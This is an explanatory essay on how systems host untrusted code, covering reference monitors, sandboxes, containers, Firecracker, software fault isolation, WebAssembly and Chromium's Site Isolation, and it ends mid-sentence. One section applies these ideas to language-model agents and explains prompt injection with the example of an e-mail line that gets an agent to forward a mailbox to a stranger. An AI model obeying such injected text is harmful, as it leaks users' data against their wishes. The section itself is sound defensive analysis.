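# How software and hardware systems host untrusted components, and what this teaches about embedding language models

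## What does it mean to host a component that is not trusted?

Most computers spend much of their time running programs that the people responsible for the machine did not write and cannot vouch for. A web browser runs scripts from the pages it opens, a phone runs apps from thousands of developers, and a cloud provider runs whatever its customers upload. In computer security, the system that runs such a program is called the host, and the program is called an untrusted component, meaning that the security of the whole system must not depend on the program behaving well. The component may behave well, but the host's designers try to limit the harm if it doesn't.

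In security, a component is trusted if the system relies on it, so that its failure breaks security, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A carefully written program inside a locked-down environment is trustworthy, even though security does not depend on it. The dangerous case is a component that is trusted but not trustworthy, and this was normal when the field began. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described operating systems of more than 100,000 instructions that ran with unrestricted access to the machine's memory. Every part of such a system had to be correct for security to hold, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to establish that for software so large and complex. Anyone who let people with different clearances share one of these machines was relying on software that had not been shown to be trustworthy.

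People run code they do not trust in three main situations. Often the code is useful but comes from strangers, like the mobile apps, JavaScript and browser extensions listed in *Isolation*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The slides also list PDF viewers and old mail servers, which an organisation may have written or chosen itself. These programs are probably faulty, and they read files and messages from anybody, so a flaw can let the sender of a message take over the program. Other components are bought and cannot be inspected. The Air Force did not control the development of the operating systems it used, and Anderson warned that someone could plant a "trap door" in one, which would stay inactive until a collaborator typed a particular string of characters. Using only security-cleared programmers for the application on top would not have helped. Much the same defence works in all three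 situations, because a limit on what a component can do applies whether the harm comes from malice, a bug or a takeover.

The host must still plan for malice. Early computers served one user at a time, so operators could run secret work separately. Time-sharing put several users' programs into memory together, with only the operating system to separate them. Anderson found that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attack. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial that became a standard text. They wrote that a safeguard users can deliberately bypass may prevent mistakes very well but give no protection against attack. The distinction matters because an attacker will search for the one input that defeats a check, even if accidents rarely produce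 it.

### The trusted computing base and its boundary

Anderson proposed relying on a small part of the operating system instead of all of it, an idea he called a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the running program's user is allowed to use it in that way. For example, a user may have permission to read a file but not to write to it.

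He set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's decisions are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. Anderson applied this to the operating system's own service routines as well, because a user's program can call on them to act for it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct. A monitor too big for anyone to check puts the designers back where they started.

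Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, described how hardware made it fast to check every memory access. The software records once, in a set of descriptors, which stretches of memory a program may use and how. The processor then compares each memory access with the descriptors and aborts any access that runs past the end of a stretch or writes where the program may only read.

The trusted computing base in Nibaldi's title is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold: the monitor, the hardware underneath, and any helper program with special privileges, such as one that lets a user lower a document's classification. If the base is correct, the rest of the system cannot break the policy, however badly it is written. Nibaldi therefore advised designers to keep anything not strictly related to security out of the base, and discouraged exceptions even to gain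 speed.

The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, usually called the Orange Book, asked designers to build the trusted computing base so that nobody needs to trust what lies outside it. A system whose monitor was too large or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement still had a trusted computing base, which might be the entire system. Calling a component "trusted" therefore means that users depend on it, not that it is trustworthy. The Orange Book added that confidence in the base gets harder to justify as the amount of code in it grows.

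The boundary runs between the base and the untrusted component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the standard picture, in which the component sends requests across the boundary and the base consults the policy, then either answers or refuses. The paper is about language models, but the picture fits an operating system equally well. The base is exposed where it receives requests, because a hostile component can send any request, including a malformed one, and the receiving code must handle it.

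Even a monitor that works correctly enforces only the policy it is given. Stanford's slides list writing that policy among the hardest parts of the job, and their sample policy for a PDF reader shows why. It has three lines: allow the temporary folder, deny the system's password file, and deny all use of the network. None of these covers the user's documents, so whether the PDF reader can open them depends on how the monitor handles cases the policy leaves out.

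### A mail program and a stranger's converter

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, five of which apply directly to hosting. The five are easiest to see in an example.

Suppose a mail program cannot display certain attachments, so the user downloads a small converter from an unknown source to turn them into pictures. The quick way to host the converter is to load it into the mail program and call it. The converter then runs with all the mail program's privileges, which are far more than it needs.

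| | What the converter could reach | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | All stored mail, the address book, the account password, the user's other files | One attachment |
| Change | Messages, settings, the mail program itself, any file the user can edit | One output picture |
| Exhaust | Memory, disk space and processor time, until the machine stalls | A fixed allowance of each |
| Send out | Anything it has read, over the network or as mail in the user's name | Nothing |

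Saltzer and Schroeder's word for the aim is confinement: letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

Least privilege, the rule that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, provides most of the protection. Under this rule, the converter loses access to the mailbox, the password, the other files and the network, and keeps only what is in the right-hand column of the table. It runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code in it can read, change or contact. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an error. The rule also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

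No designer will think of everything. Suppose nobody considered the clipboard, where the user may have just copied a password. Under fail-safe defaults, the converter gets only what someone has explicitly granted, so it does not get the clipboard. (If the monitor worked this way, the PDF policy above would not need its line about the password file.) The argument for this principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant something the converter needs, the converter fails and the designer soon finds out, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed because the converter still works.

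Complete mediation requires checking every access and being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering earlier answers. If the converter stays in memory between jobs, its right to read an attachment has to end when the job for that attachment ends. If the mail program checked only once and reused the answer, the converter could still read the old attachment. The mail program also has to check the finished picture, which crosses the boundary in the other direction, because its display code has to read the picture and a malformed one could be used to attack the host.

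Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Here, the host needs only two operations, one to hand the converter an attachment and one to take back a picture. Letting the converter also look up the sender's name or fetch a missing font from the web would be convenient, but each addition would restore access that least privilege removed and add code to the trusted computing base. Saltzer and Schroeder insisted on economy in protection code because ordinary users do not attempt improper access, so ordinary use does not reveal the flaws that would permit it. Somebody has to find those flaws by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there is not much of it.

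The last of the five, psychological acceptability, is about the user. A mail program could ask for each attachment whether the converter may use the file system, but many people would learn to click yes. Instead, the click that opens an attachment could give the converter access to that attachment and nothing else. The rule would then match what the user already believed was happening, and the user would have no permission question to answer wrongly.

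A converter under all these limits can still return a false picture, such as an invoice with the wrong account number, because restricting its access does not make its output correct. It may also leak information through a covert channel, a path that nobody designed to carry information. And if the mail program acts on the converter's requests without checking whose authority they carry, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own privileges for a component that has none.

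Smith (2012) reviewed security textbooks and products and found that, of the five principles, least privilege and fail-safe defaults were still widely followed and the other three were mostly neglected. Vendors sell new features, which works against simplicity. Passwords remain in use although people have never used them as intended. He argued that complete mediation had become obsolete because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each inspect only part of the network traffic, and none can decide alone what to allow.

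That last argument is weaker for a host with one converter on one machine, because it can still route every request through a single point. The complaint about simplicity is harder to dismiss. Smith noted that a Unix system of the 1970s could support a dozen users in a megabyte of memory, while one user of a 2012 desktop easily consumed a gigabyte. Much of that gigabyte is application code, which need not be in the base, but the operating system under the converter usually is, and it has grown too.

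### When the component is a language model

A language model is a program, trained on large quantities of text, that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when other software connects it to tools that let it act on other systems. The model writes a request, called a tool call, in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent mail, summarise what happened and save the summary. The agent might search the mail, retrieve some messages and write a file.

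When an agent handles e-mail, its model reads messages written by other people in the same stream as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. For example, a line in an e-mail might get the agent to forward the mailbox to a stranger. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a flat ban on following outside instructions would not work, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation, for instance, is outside text that ought to change what the agent does.

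Stanford's slides list AI agents as untrusted code, alongside browsers and old mail servers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumptions about how the model will behave and calls for enforcing security outside it. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that security principles from 1975 should apply to agents as they have to other systems.

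Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that handles mail than to the converter. The converter needed one attachment and no means of sending anything, so its host's designer could settle its permissions once. The agent has to search the mailbox, and if it answers messages it has to send them, so the designer cannot simply remove the dangerous entries from the table. What the agent needs also changes with every request, and the user states the request in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it unsafe to use a model as the reference monitor, because a monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time still leaves an attacker the other one per cent. It is an open question how far designs developed for converters, scripts and device drivers carry over to such an agent.

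## How is foreign code kept inside a boundary?

In the mail example, the quick way to host the converter was to load it into the mail program, which gave it all of that program's privileges. The oldest alternative is to run it as a separate process. A process is a running program with its own address space, a private map from the addresses the program uses to the machine's physical memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes these maps, and the processor applies them to every memory access. The converter then cannot read the mail program's memory, because none of the converter's addresses map to it.

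The maps would be useless if the converter could rewrite them, so processors also have privilege levels, often drawn as concentric rings. The kernel runs in the innermost ring, ring 0. Ordinary programs run in an outer ring, where the processor blocks any instruction that would change the maps or control a device directly. To open a file or use the network, a program makes a system call. It puts a request number and arguments in the processor's registers, then executes a special instruction that passes control to the kernel.

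Calls between separate processes are slow. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) listed the steps in a single call: entering the kernel, copying the arguments, saving the registers, switching address maps and leaving the kernel, then repeating these steps for the reply. On a DECstation, a workstation of the time, they measured about 205 microseconds for a round trip through the operating system's standard channel, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary procedure call. A user opening one attachment would not notice the delay, but a database that calls an untrusted function for every record would become much slower.

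A process also keeps most of its user's rights. The converter can no longer read the address book from the mail program's memory, but the kernel still lets it open the address book file because the user owns that file.

### Filtering system calls

A process can affect files, devices and networks only through system calls, so a host can confine it by refusing some of them. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes Janus, an early attempt at this from the University of California, Berkeley. Janus paused the program at each system call until a monitor, itself an ordinary process, allowed or refused the call. The monitor needed the program's current directory to interpret file names, so it had to keep its own copy of much of the kernel's state. It also received no information about whether the calls it approved succeeded.

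A monitor that checks requests outside the kernel leaves a gap between the check and the action. In an example from Stanford's slides, a program asks to open a harmless file called "foo" and the monitor approves. Before the kernel acts, a second process replaces "foo" with a link to the password file, which the kernel then opens. The monitor checked every request, as complete mediation requires, but the name it approved referred to a different file by the time the kernel opened it.

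Linux can filter a process's system calls inside the kernel, using seccomp-BPF. The host attaches a short program, the filter, to the process, and the kernel runs it at every system call. The filter reads the call's number and arguments and can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Nobody can remove a filter once it is in place, and the process's later child processes inherit it.

The filter cannot follow an argument that points to something else in memory. A file name is such an argument, so seccomp can stop a program from opening any files but not from opening one particular file. Following the pointer would bring back the timing gap, since another thread could change the name after the check. This limit isn't a problem for the converter, because the mail program can open the attachment and an empty picture file and pass both to it. The converter's filter then needs to allow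 little more than reading, writing and exiting.

Most software needs far more system calls. In *Firecracker*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) write that a trivial Linux program needs at least 15 different ones. They cite a count of 224 for a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04, plus 52 varieties of a catch-all call named ioctl. A host that must run any program a customer brings has to allow most of those calls.

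### Containers

A container is a group of processes that appears to have a machine to itself. Linux builds one from several mechanisms. Namespaces give the group its own lists of processes, users and network interfaces, control groups limit its memory and processor time, and a changed root directory hides the rest of the file system. A seccomp filter limits the system calls the group can make, and Agache and colleagues regard this filter as the most important part for security. Docker, the best-known container software, supplies a default filter that blocks many calls, and whoever starts the container can replace it with a stricter one.

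All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so the interface is whatever part of that kernel the filter leaves open. Blocking another call puts some kernel code out of an attacker's reach, but it also breaks any program that needs the call. Agache and colleagues cite a study that found only 3 per cent of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so blocking rarely used calls should put a disproportionate share of the bugs out of reach.

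Like system calls, the /proc directory is a problem. Linux publishes information about the running system there, and many programs read it. Agache and colleagues cite two vulnerabilities, catalogued in 2017 and 2018, as evidence that it is hard to keep /proc from revealing information about one container to another.

Some systems avoid the choice between safety and compatibility by putting a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor runs this second kernel as an ordinary process. The program in the container makes its usual system calls, and gVisor handles them using a much smaller set of services from the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over gVisor through a bug still has to get past the host's kernel. This approach requires rewriting much of an operating system, and programs can fail wherever the rewritten version behaves differently from the original.

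### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the untrusted code a real kernel of its own, called the guest kernel, which the host also treats as hostile. The code can make any system call, because its calls go to the guest kernel. Processor features keep the guest kernel inside its own memory. When the guest uses a disk or a network card, it goes through a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, that imitates the device. This shrinks the interface that must be secured from a kernel's system calls to a few imitated devices and the processor's own rules.

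According to Stanford's slides, this design relies on the assumption that malicious software may take over everything inside the virtual machine but cannot get out. That holds only if the software underneath has no exploitable bugs, and that software can be large. QEMU, the monitor that most Linux systems used, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and imitated over 40 devices. It also relied on another 120,000 lines in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines.

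Amazon kept KVM and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, a monitor of about 50,000 lines written in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Firecracker offers the guest a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The disk is a plain array of blocks, so the guest has to run its own file system. Agache and colleagues chose this for security, because sharing the host's file system would have exposed a lot of complex kernel code to the guest.

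The design also allows for a bug in Firecracker itself. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer locks Firecracker into a sandbox built from the same mechanisms as a container, which permits only 24 system calls and 30 forms of ioctl. A guest that took over Firecracker would still be confined to this sandbox. KVM has no such second barrier because it is part of the host's kernel.

Virtual machines used to be too slow and too big for small jobs. Agache and colleagues put their typical start-up time at several seconds, whereas Firecracker reaches the customer's code in as little as 125 milliseconds, or 150 with the full production set-up. Much of the speedup comes from a stripped-down guest kernel. In their tests, the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds to the start-up time, and QEMU with the stripped-down kernel was about 50 milliseconds slower than Firecracker.

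Memory made more difference. Firecracker used about 3 megabytes for each virtual machine on top of the guest's own memory, and QEMU used about 131. Amazon's smallest functions have 128 megabytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of them without overhead. QEMU's overhead for 8,000 virtual machines would take more than the whole terabyte, while Firecracker's would take about 24 gigabytes.

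Input and output were slower in a Firecracker guest than on the host. The test machine's disks could serve more than 340,000 small reads a second, but a guest got about 13,000 because that version of Firecracker handled them one at a time. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second in the guest, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve disk performance and said network speed had not limited them in production.

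### Checking the code instead of separating it

Wahbe and colleagues wanted to isolate untrusted code without the delay of switching between processes. One of their examples was POSTGRES, a database whose users could add their own data types, such as polygons, by loading compiled code into the database's process. A bug in the polygon code could corrupt the whole database. Their technique, software fault isolation, leaves the foreign module in the host's process but alters the module's machine code so that it cannot write or jump outside its own region of memory.

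Each module gets two segments, one for code and one for data, so it cannot overwrite its own instructions after the host has checked them. Every address in a segment begins with the same digits. For example, if the data segment covers hexadecimal addresses 12300000 to 123FFFFF, the first three digits identify the segment and the last five give a position inside it.

An instruction may store a value at whatever address is in register A. Nobody can know in advance what A will contain, so the compiler adds two instructions before the store and makes the store use another register, D.

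| Step | A holds an address in the segment | A holds an address elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of A | 12345678 | 7A5B6C7D |
| 1. D = A AND 000FFFFF | 00045678 | 000B6C7D |
| 2. D = D OR 12300000 | 12345678 | 123B6C7D |
| 3. Store the value at address D | Lands where intended | Lands in the module's own data |

The first instruction clears the three leading digits and the second sets them to 123. This leaves a correct address unchanged and turns a wrong one into an address in the module's own segment, where the write can damage only the module. Bugs are hard to find because the error isn't reported, so Wahbe and colleagues also offered a slower version that compares the leading digits and stops the module if they are wrong.

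All this would be pointless if the module could skip the first two steps. If the store still used register A, the module could put the address of the user's password in A and jump straight to step 3. Restricting jumps to the module's own code would not help, because step 3 is part of that code.

The reserved register D closes this hole. Only the inserted instructions may change D, so it holds an address in the data segment whenever the module can jump. If the module jumps to step 3, it writes to an address that an earlier sequence already made safe. If it jumps to step 2, the instruction changes nothing, because the leading digits are already 123. Jumps to computed addresses are restricted in the same way, using a second reserved register and the code segment's leading digits.

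The host does not have to trust the compiler to do this properly, because a verifier checks the machine code when the host loads a module and rejects the module if a reserved register could end up with a bad value. The module also cannot make system calls directly. It has to call trusted code in the host, which checks whether each system call is safe.

Across a set of benchmark programs on the DECstation, the added instructions increased running time by an average of 4.3 per cent when they guarded only writes and jumps, and by 21.8 per cent when they guarded reads as well. Without guarded reads, the converter could read every message the mail program had in memory, although it could not alter them. This is enough protection against a buggy module, but not against one designed to steal data, unless the host is certain that the module has no way to send anything out.

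In return, a call into the module took about 1.1 microseconds instead of 205. Wahbe and colleagues worked out when the exchange pays. Let *t*<sub>c</sub> be the share of time an application spends crossing between separate processes, *t*<sub>d</sub> the share it spends running untrusted code, *h* the slowdown of that code, and *r* the cost of a software crossing as a fraction of a hardware one. Then:

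savings = (1 − *r*) *t*<sub>c</sub> − *h* *t*<sub>d</sub>

If an application spends 10 per cent of its time crossing the boundary and the rest in untrusted code, and the software method slows that code by 4.3 per cent, the method is faster overall once its crossings take 39 per cent less time than crossings between separate processes. On four POSTGRES queries, it added between 1.7 and 5.7 per cent to the running time, compared with an estimated 19 to 39 per cent for separate processes.

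That comparison overstates the software method's advantage, because the estimate used the operating system's slow standard channel, which took about 2,000 times as long as a procedure call. Spring, the fastest system that Wahbe and colleagues cite, took 73 times as long. Their own crossings took about 11 times as long, so the software method would still have had a clear advantage in the 10 per cent case.

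### Native Client

The argument about register D depends on the verifier and the processor reading the same instructions. Every instruction has the same length on the DECstation's processor, but lengths vary on the Intel x86 processors in most personal computers. There, a jump into the middle of a long instruction makes the processor read the rest of it as a different instruction, which the verifier never checked. McCamant and Morrisett adapted the technique to x86 in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006) by padding the code so that jumps could land only at regular intervals.

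*Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes Google's browser sandbox of the same name, which builds on this to run compiled programs such as games. The code is divided into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may straddle two blocks. Before every jump to a computed address, an extra instruction clears the last five bits of the address, rounding it down to a multiple of 32. For example, a jump aimed at hexadecimal address 10047 lands at 10040. Every block starts with an instruction that the validator, Native Client's version of the verifier, has read. The rounding instruction and the jump must be in the same block, so no computed jump can land between them.

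Native Client also forbids the processor's normal instruction for returning from a function, which reads its destination from memory. Another thread could change that destination after it has been checked, which is the "foo" problem on a much smaller scale.

To restrict access to data, Yee and colleagues used a feature of 32-bit x86 processors that limits a program to one stretch of memory. The processor itself checks reads and writes, so Native Client could stop a module from reading the browser's memory without adding instructions. The SPEC2000 benchmark programs ran less than 5 per cent slower on average, and the worst of them 12 to 13 per cent slower. The padding made some programs much bigger, in one case by more than half. Google also added an outer sandbox that filtered system calls in case the first one failed, but these measurements exclude it.

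The validator had fewer than 600 statements of C, about as close as anyone has come to meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to check. Yee and colleagues still found critical bugs in it when they tested it with random and altered programs, and a contest Google ran in 2009 turned up more flaws in Native Client. Morrisett told The Register (2011) that the validator was a particular worry, though by then he thought the system "pretty robust".

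### WebAssembly

Native Client's original modules were machine code for one kind of processor. According to course slides from SecAppDev, Google announced in 2017 that it would drop the system in favour of WebAssembly. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Zakai, Haas and colleagues, 2017) introduced WebAssembly, an instruction set for an imaginary processor. Compilers for C, C++, Rust and other languages can produce it, and an engine in the browser translates it into instructions for the real processor.

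Much of what Native Client had to check for cannot be expressed in WebAssembly, which has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address. A branch can go only to certain places within the same function. When a module calls a function through a pointer, the engine looks the function up in a table and checks that it has the expected type. The engine stores return addresses where the module cannot access them. The module's ordinary data goes into an array of bytes called linear memory, and the engine must block any access beyond its end.

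A WebAssembly module cannot make system calls. It can call only its own functions and those the host provides, so the host decides how much access the module has. A mail program could give a file converter no outside functions, but a web page can give a module access to anything JavaScript can do, and a server program may offer a function that runs commands on the machine.

The compiler now has to be trusted as well. With Native Client, it did not need to be trusted, because the validator checked its output. A WebAssembly engine is itself a compiler, and if it translates a safe module into unsafe machine code, the boundary fails. In wingolog's *on "binary security of webassembly"* (2020), an engineer who worked on Firefox's engine wrote that adding features to it meant writing bugs, almost all of them security bugs.

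How much slower WebAssembly runs than native code depends on the programs tested. Zakai and colleagues tested 24 small scientific programs and found that seven ran within 10 per cent of native speed. In *Not So Fast*, Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) objected that these programs were only about 100 lines each and did not resemble the applications WebAssembly was meant for. They ran the larger SPEC programs and found that WebAssembly took on average 1.45 times as long as native code in Firefox and 1.55 times as long in Chrome, and 2.5 times as long in the worst case. They attributed part of the gap to safety checks and part to compilers' poor use of the processor's registers, which better engines could fix. By 2019, engines had improved enough to run 13 of the 24 small programs within 10 per cent of native speed.

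#### The module's own data

Isolating a module from its host does not protect the data inside the module. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) distinguishes between host security, which protects the system from a malicious module, and binary security, which protects a benign but faulty module from whoever supplies its input.

"Everything Old Is New Again: Binary Security of WebAssembly" reports that memory errors were easier to exploit inside WebAssembly programs than in ordinary ones. Operating systems and compilers have added several defences against memory errors in C and C++. They leave unmapped gaps between areas of memory, so that a write running past the end of one area crashes the program. They also make constants read-only, place memory areas at random addresses, and put a marker value on the stack to detect overwrites. WebAssembly's linear memory had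 none of these defences. It is a single array in which every byte is writable, so a write that runs past the end of one object continues into the next.

A malformed attachment could therefore take over a WebAssembly converter more easily than a native one. An attacker can't overwrite return addresses, but Lehmann and colleagues found that about half of the functions in the programs they examined could be called through a value stored in linear memory. An attacker who overwrites that value can make the module call a different function of the same type.

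The WebAssembly designers' argument that a buggy module can at worst corrupt its own memory holds for a converter that can call no outside functions and has only one attachment to process. If the module keeps other people's attachments in memory, the bug can corrupt their data too. If it can call a host function that runs text as code, an attacker who overwrites one of the module's supposedly constant strings can make the host run text of the attacker's choosing. Lehmann and colleagues built working attacks of this general kind for browsers, servers and a stand-alone engine.

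### Choosing a boundary for strangers' code

The benchmarks were run on different machines decades apart, so we cannot use them to rank these mechanisms by speed, but we can compare what an attacker gains from a bug in each.

| Mechanism | What has to work correctly | What one serious bug can give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered process or container | The host's kernel, wherever the filter leaves it open | The host and every other container on it |
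| Second kernel in user space (gVisor) | That kernel, and the host's kernel behind it | A confined process, which then needs a second bug |
| Firecracker | The processor, KVM, the monitor and the host's kernel | A jailed process if the bug is in the monitor, the host if it is in KVM |
| Software fault isolation (1993) | The verifier and the trusted code that handles calls | Everything the program that loaded the module can do |
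| Native Client | The validator and the trusted code that handles calls | A process inside the outer sandbox |
| WebAssembly | The engine and the functions the host provides | The process running the engine, with whatever rights it has |

Amazon had to make this choice for Lambda, a service that runs short programs, called functions, for hundreds of thousands of customers. At first it used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's functions. Its engineers did not trust containers alone to separate customers, and they disliked that blocking system calls for security could break customers' programs. They also found it hard to pack functions efficiently into virtual machines of a fixed size.

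Amazon considered using a language engine to isolate customers' code in Lambda, as browsers do with WebAssembly and JavaScript. Some such designs run several customers' code in one process, which makes it harder to resist Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether the program needs them. Amazon rejected the approach because Lambda customers may upload any Linux program, in any language. In 2018, it began moving each function into its own Firecracker virtual machine, and by 2020 Lambda was handling trillions of requests a month this way.

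Agache and colleagues hoped that virtual machines would replace Linux containers as the industry standard for isolating container workloads. Their case is strongest for a company like Amazon, which runs code from anyone with an account and has the resources to write its own virtual machine monitor. It is weaker for a firm that uses containers to separate its own programs, because that firm is mostly guarding against faults and takeovers in software it chose, and a well-filtered container takes less effort.

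Even Lambda reuses a virtual machine for successive requests to the same function, for up to 12 hours, because starting a new one each time would be too slow. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds one to a counter and returns increasing numbers as requests arrive. If a function leaves one user's data in memory, the data will still be there when the next user's request arrives, so the customer who wrote the function is responsible for keeping users' data separate.

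## How do browsers run code from strangers?

Amazon can give each Lambda function its own virtual machine because the functions have little to do with one another. Web pages are harder to separate because they include content from each other. A news page may contain an advertisement from one company, a video from another and a map from a third, each with its own scripts. Browsers have run strangers' code in this way since the 1990s, often while the user is logged in to their bank in another tab.

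Suppose a user logs in to bank.com and then visits attacker.com. At login, the bank gave the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. A script on attacker.com can open bank.com in a new window. The browser sends the cookie with the request, so the window shows the user's real balance.

The same-origin policy stops the script from reading that balance. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port number, and a script may read another page only if that page has the same origin as the script's own page. The policy is looser about including content from other origins, because much of the web depends on it. A page on attacker.com may display an image from bank.com or run a script from it.

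The browser's own code enforces this policy. In mid-2000s browsers, that code ran in the same process as the scripts it checked, and both pages were in that process's memory. An attacker who found a bug in, for example, the image-display code could make the process run instructions the attacker chose, and these could read the bank's page directly from memory, bypassing the check. The monitor was neither tamper-proof nor always invoked, so it failed the first two of Anderson's requirements.

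### Separating the page from the user's files

Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single process, usually with all the user's rights, so the attacker could also exploit a bug in how the browser displayed a page to install software or read the user's files.

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a different design, which Google used for Chrome in 2008. Chromium is the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. A privileged browser process manages files, windows, network connections, cookies and saved passwords. Separate processes called renderers, roughly one for each tab, parse the HTML, run the scripts and decode the images to turn pages into pictures. Each renderer runs in a sandbox where the operating system denies almost every request, so it has to send its requests to the browser process instead.

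The designers put most of the historically buggy code in the renderer, even where this was awkward. For example, the browser process downloads a site's icon but sends the file to a renderer for decoding. The renderer returns an uncompressed bitmap, which the browser process copies to the screen.

Some pages, such as webmail pages that let people attach documents, need the user's files. The browser process displays the file picker and treats the user's choice as permission for the page's renderer to upload that file. The user doesn't have to answer a separate permission question, just as when clicking an attachment in the mail example.

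To test the design, Barth and colleagues worked out where 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008 would have been in Chromium. Of these, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code. The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54, or 70 per cent, because they would have been in the renderer. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and the researchers could not place the other five. Eight of the 11 came from passing badly checked input to the operating system, and more sandboxing would probably not have helped, because some part of the browser has to call the operating system.

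A "contained" attack could still reach a user's data from other websites, as a bug that the team found before Chrome's release shows. A flaw in the renderer's handling of XML, a common data format, let a page request content from elsewhere and read it. The browser process blocked a test page's request for a file on the user's disk, but it fetched content from other websites because those requests looked like ordinary requests for images or scripts. Only the renderer enforced the same-origin policy, so an attacker who took over a renderer could obtain the cookies and saved passwords for every site.

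Barth and colleagues accepted this for compatibility. Many existing sites did not work in earlier research browsers, which had isolated sites or pages from each other. Leaving the policy to the renderer also kept the browser process's checks simple.

### Treating the renderer as hostile

The 2008 design was meant to protect the user's files from a hostile renderer, but it relied on the renderer to keep one site's data from another. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) removed that reliance in *Site Isolation*. They assumed that an attacker could control a renderer completely and send the browser process any message. For example, a renderer displaying attacker.com could request bank.com's cookies. They also accounted for attackers who could only read a renderer's memory, which Spectre had made possible without any bug in the browser.

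Under Site Isolation, a renderer may hold documents from only one site, and the browser process records which site that is. When the renderer requests cookies, passwords or stored data, the browser process checks the request against this record instead of relying on the renderer to identify its site. A properly working renderer would never request another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign that the renderer has been taken over and shut it down.

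A page that contains a frame from another site now needs two renderers, and the browser has to combine their images without giving either renderer access to the other's image. Even searching the page for a word involves several processes, and the browser must not reveal to one frame's renderer whether the word appears in another site's frame. The change took five years and about 450,000 new or altered lines of code.

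A site is broader than an origin. For example, mail.example.com and shop.example.com are different origins but belong to the same site, so they may share a renderer. Reis and colleagues chose the broader unit because scripts can change a running page's origin, which happens in up to 13.4 per cent of page loads.

Separate processes protect a secret only if the browser keeps it out of the attacker's process. A page on attacker.com could request a bank statement as though it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore blocks HTML, JSON and XML files from other sites before they reach the renderer, because these files often contain private data and pages rarely need to include them.

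The filter can't rely on the labels that websites attach to their files, because many sites label scripts as HTML. Blocking by label alone would have stopped 20 per cent of responses. Chrome also checks the beginning of each file to confirm its type, which brings the figure below 1 per cent. If the type is still unclear, the filter lets the response through unless the site has told browsers not to guess. Reis and colleagues chose this default, the opposite of a fail-safe one, to avoid breaking existing sites.

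They measured the overhead on Chrome users' computers over two weeks in October 2018. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 per cent because each renderer did less work. The time until a page showed its first content rose by at most 2.25 per cent, partly because Chrome started the new process while waiting for the network and kept a spare one ready. Going back or forward to a recent page slowed more, because there was often no network wait during which to start the process. At the faster end of the range, the time rose from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

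Chrome's developers received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages in the six months before Site Isolation launched, and two in the six months after. Site Isolation already prevented those two from doing harm on desktop computers. The numbers are small, and researchers may have moved on to other kinds of bug. Site Isolation leaves images and media from other sites in the renderer, and Reis and colleagues list 14 bugs that let an attacker steal them.

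According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates all sites on desktop computers but only sites that users log into on Android. Firefox began introducing its own version of site isolation in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that only the operating system's separation of processes could provide the memory protection needed against attacks like Spectre.

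### The Rule of 2

The browser process still has to handle data from renderers and the network, and a bug there can give an attacker the user's full rights. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* limits this risk by allowing code to have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it is written in an unsafe language, and it runs with high privilege. An unsafe language, such as C or C++, does not prevent a program from reading or writing the wrong part of memory.

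PNG, a common image format, is complicated, and its C decoder has had memory bugs. Anyone can put a PNG on a web page. A developer who wants the browser to display one has these choices:

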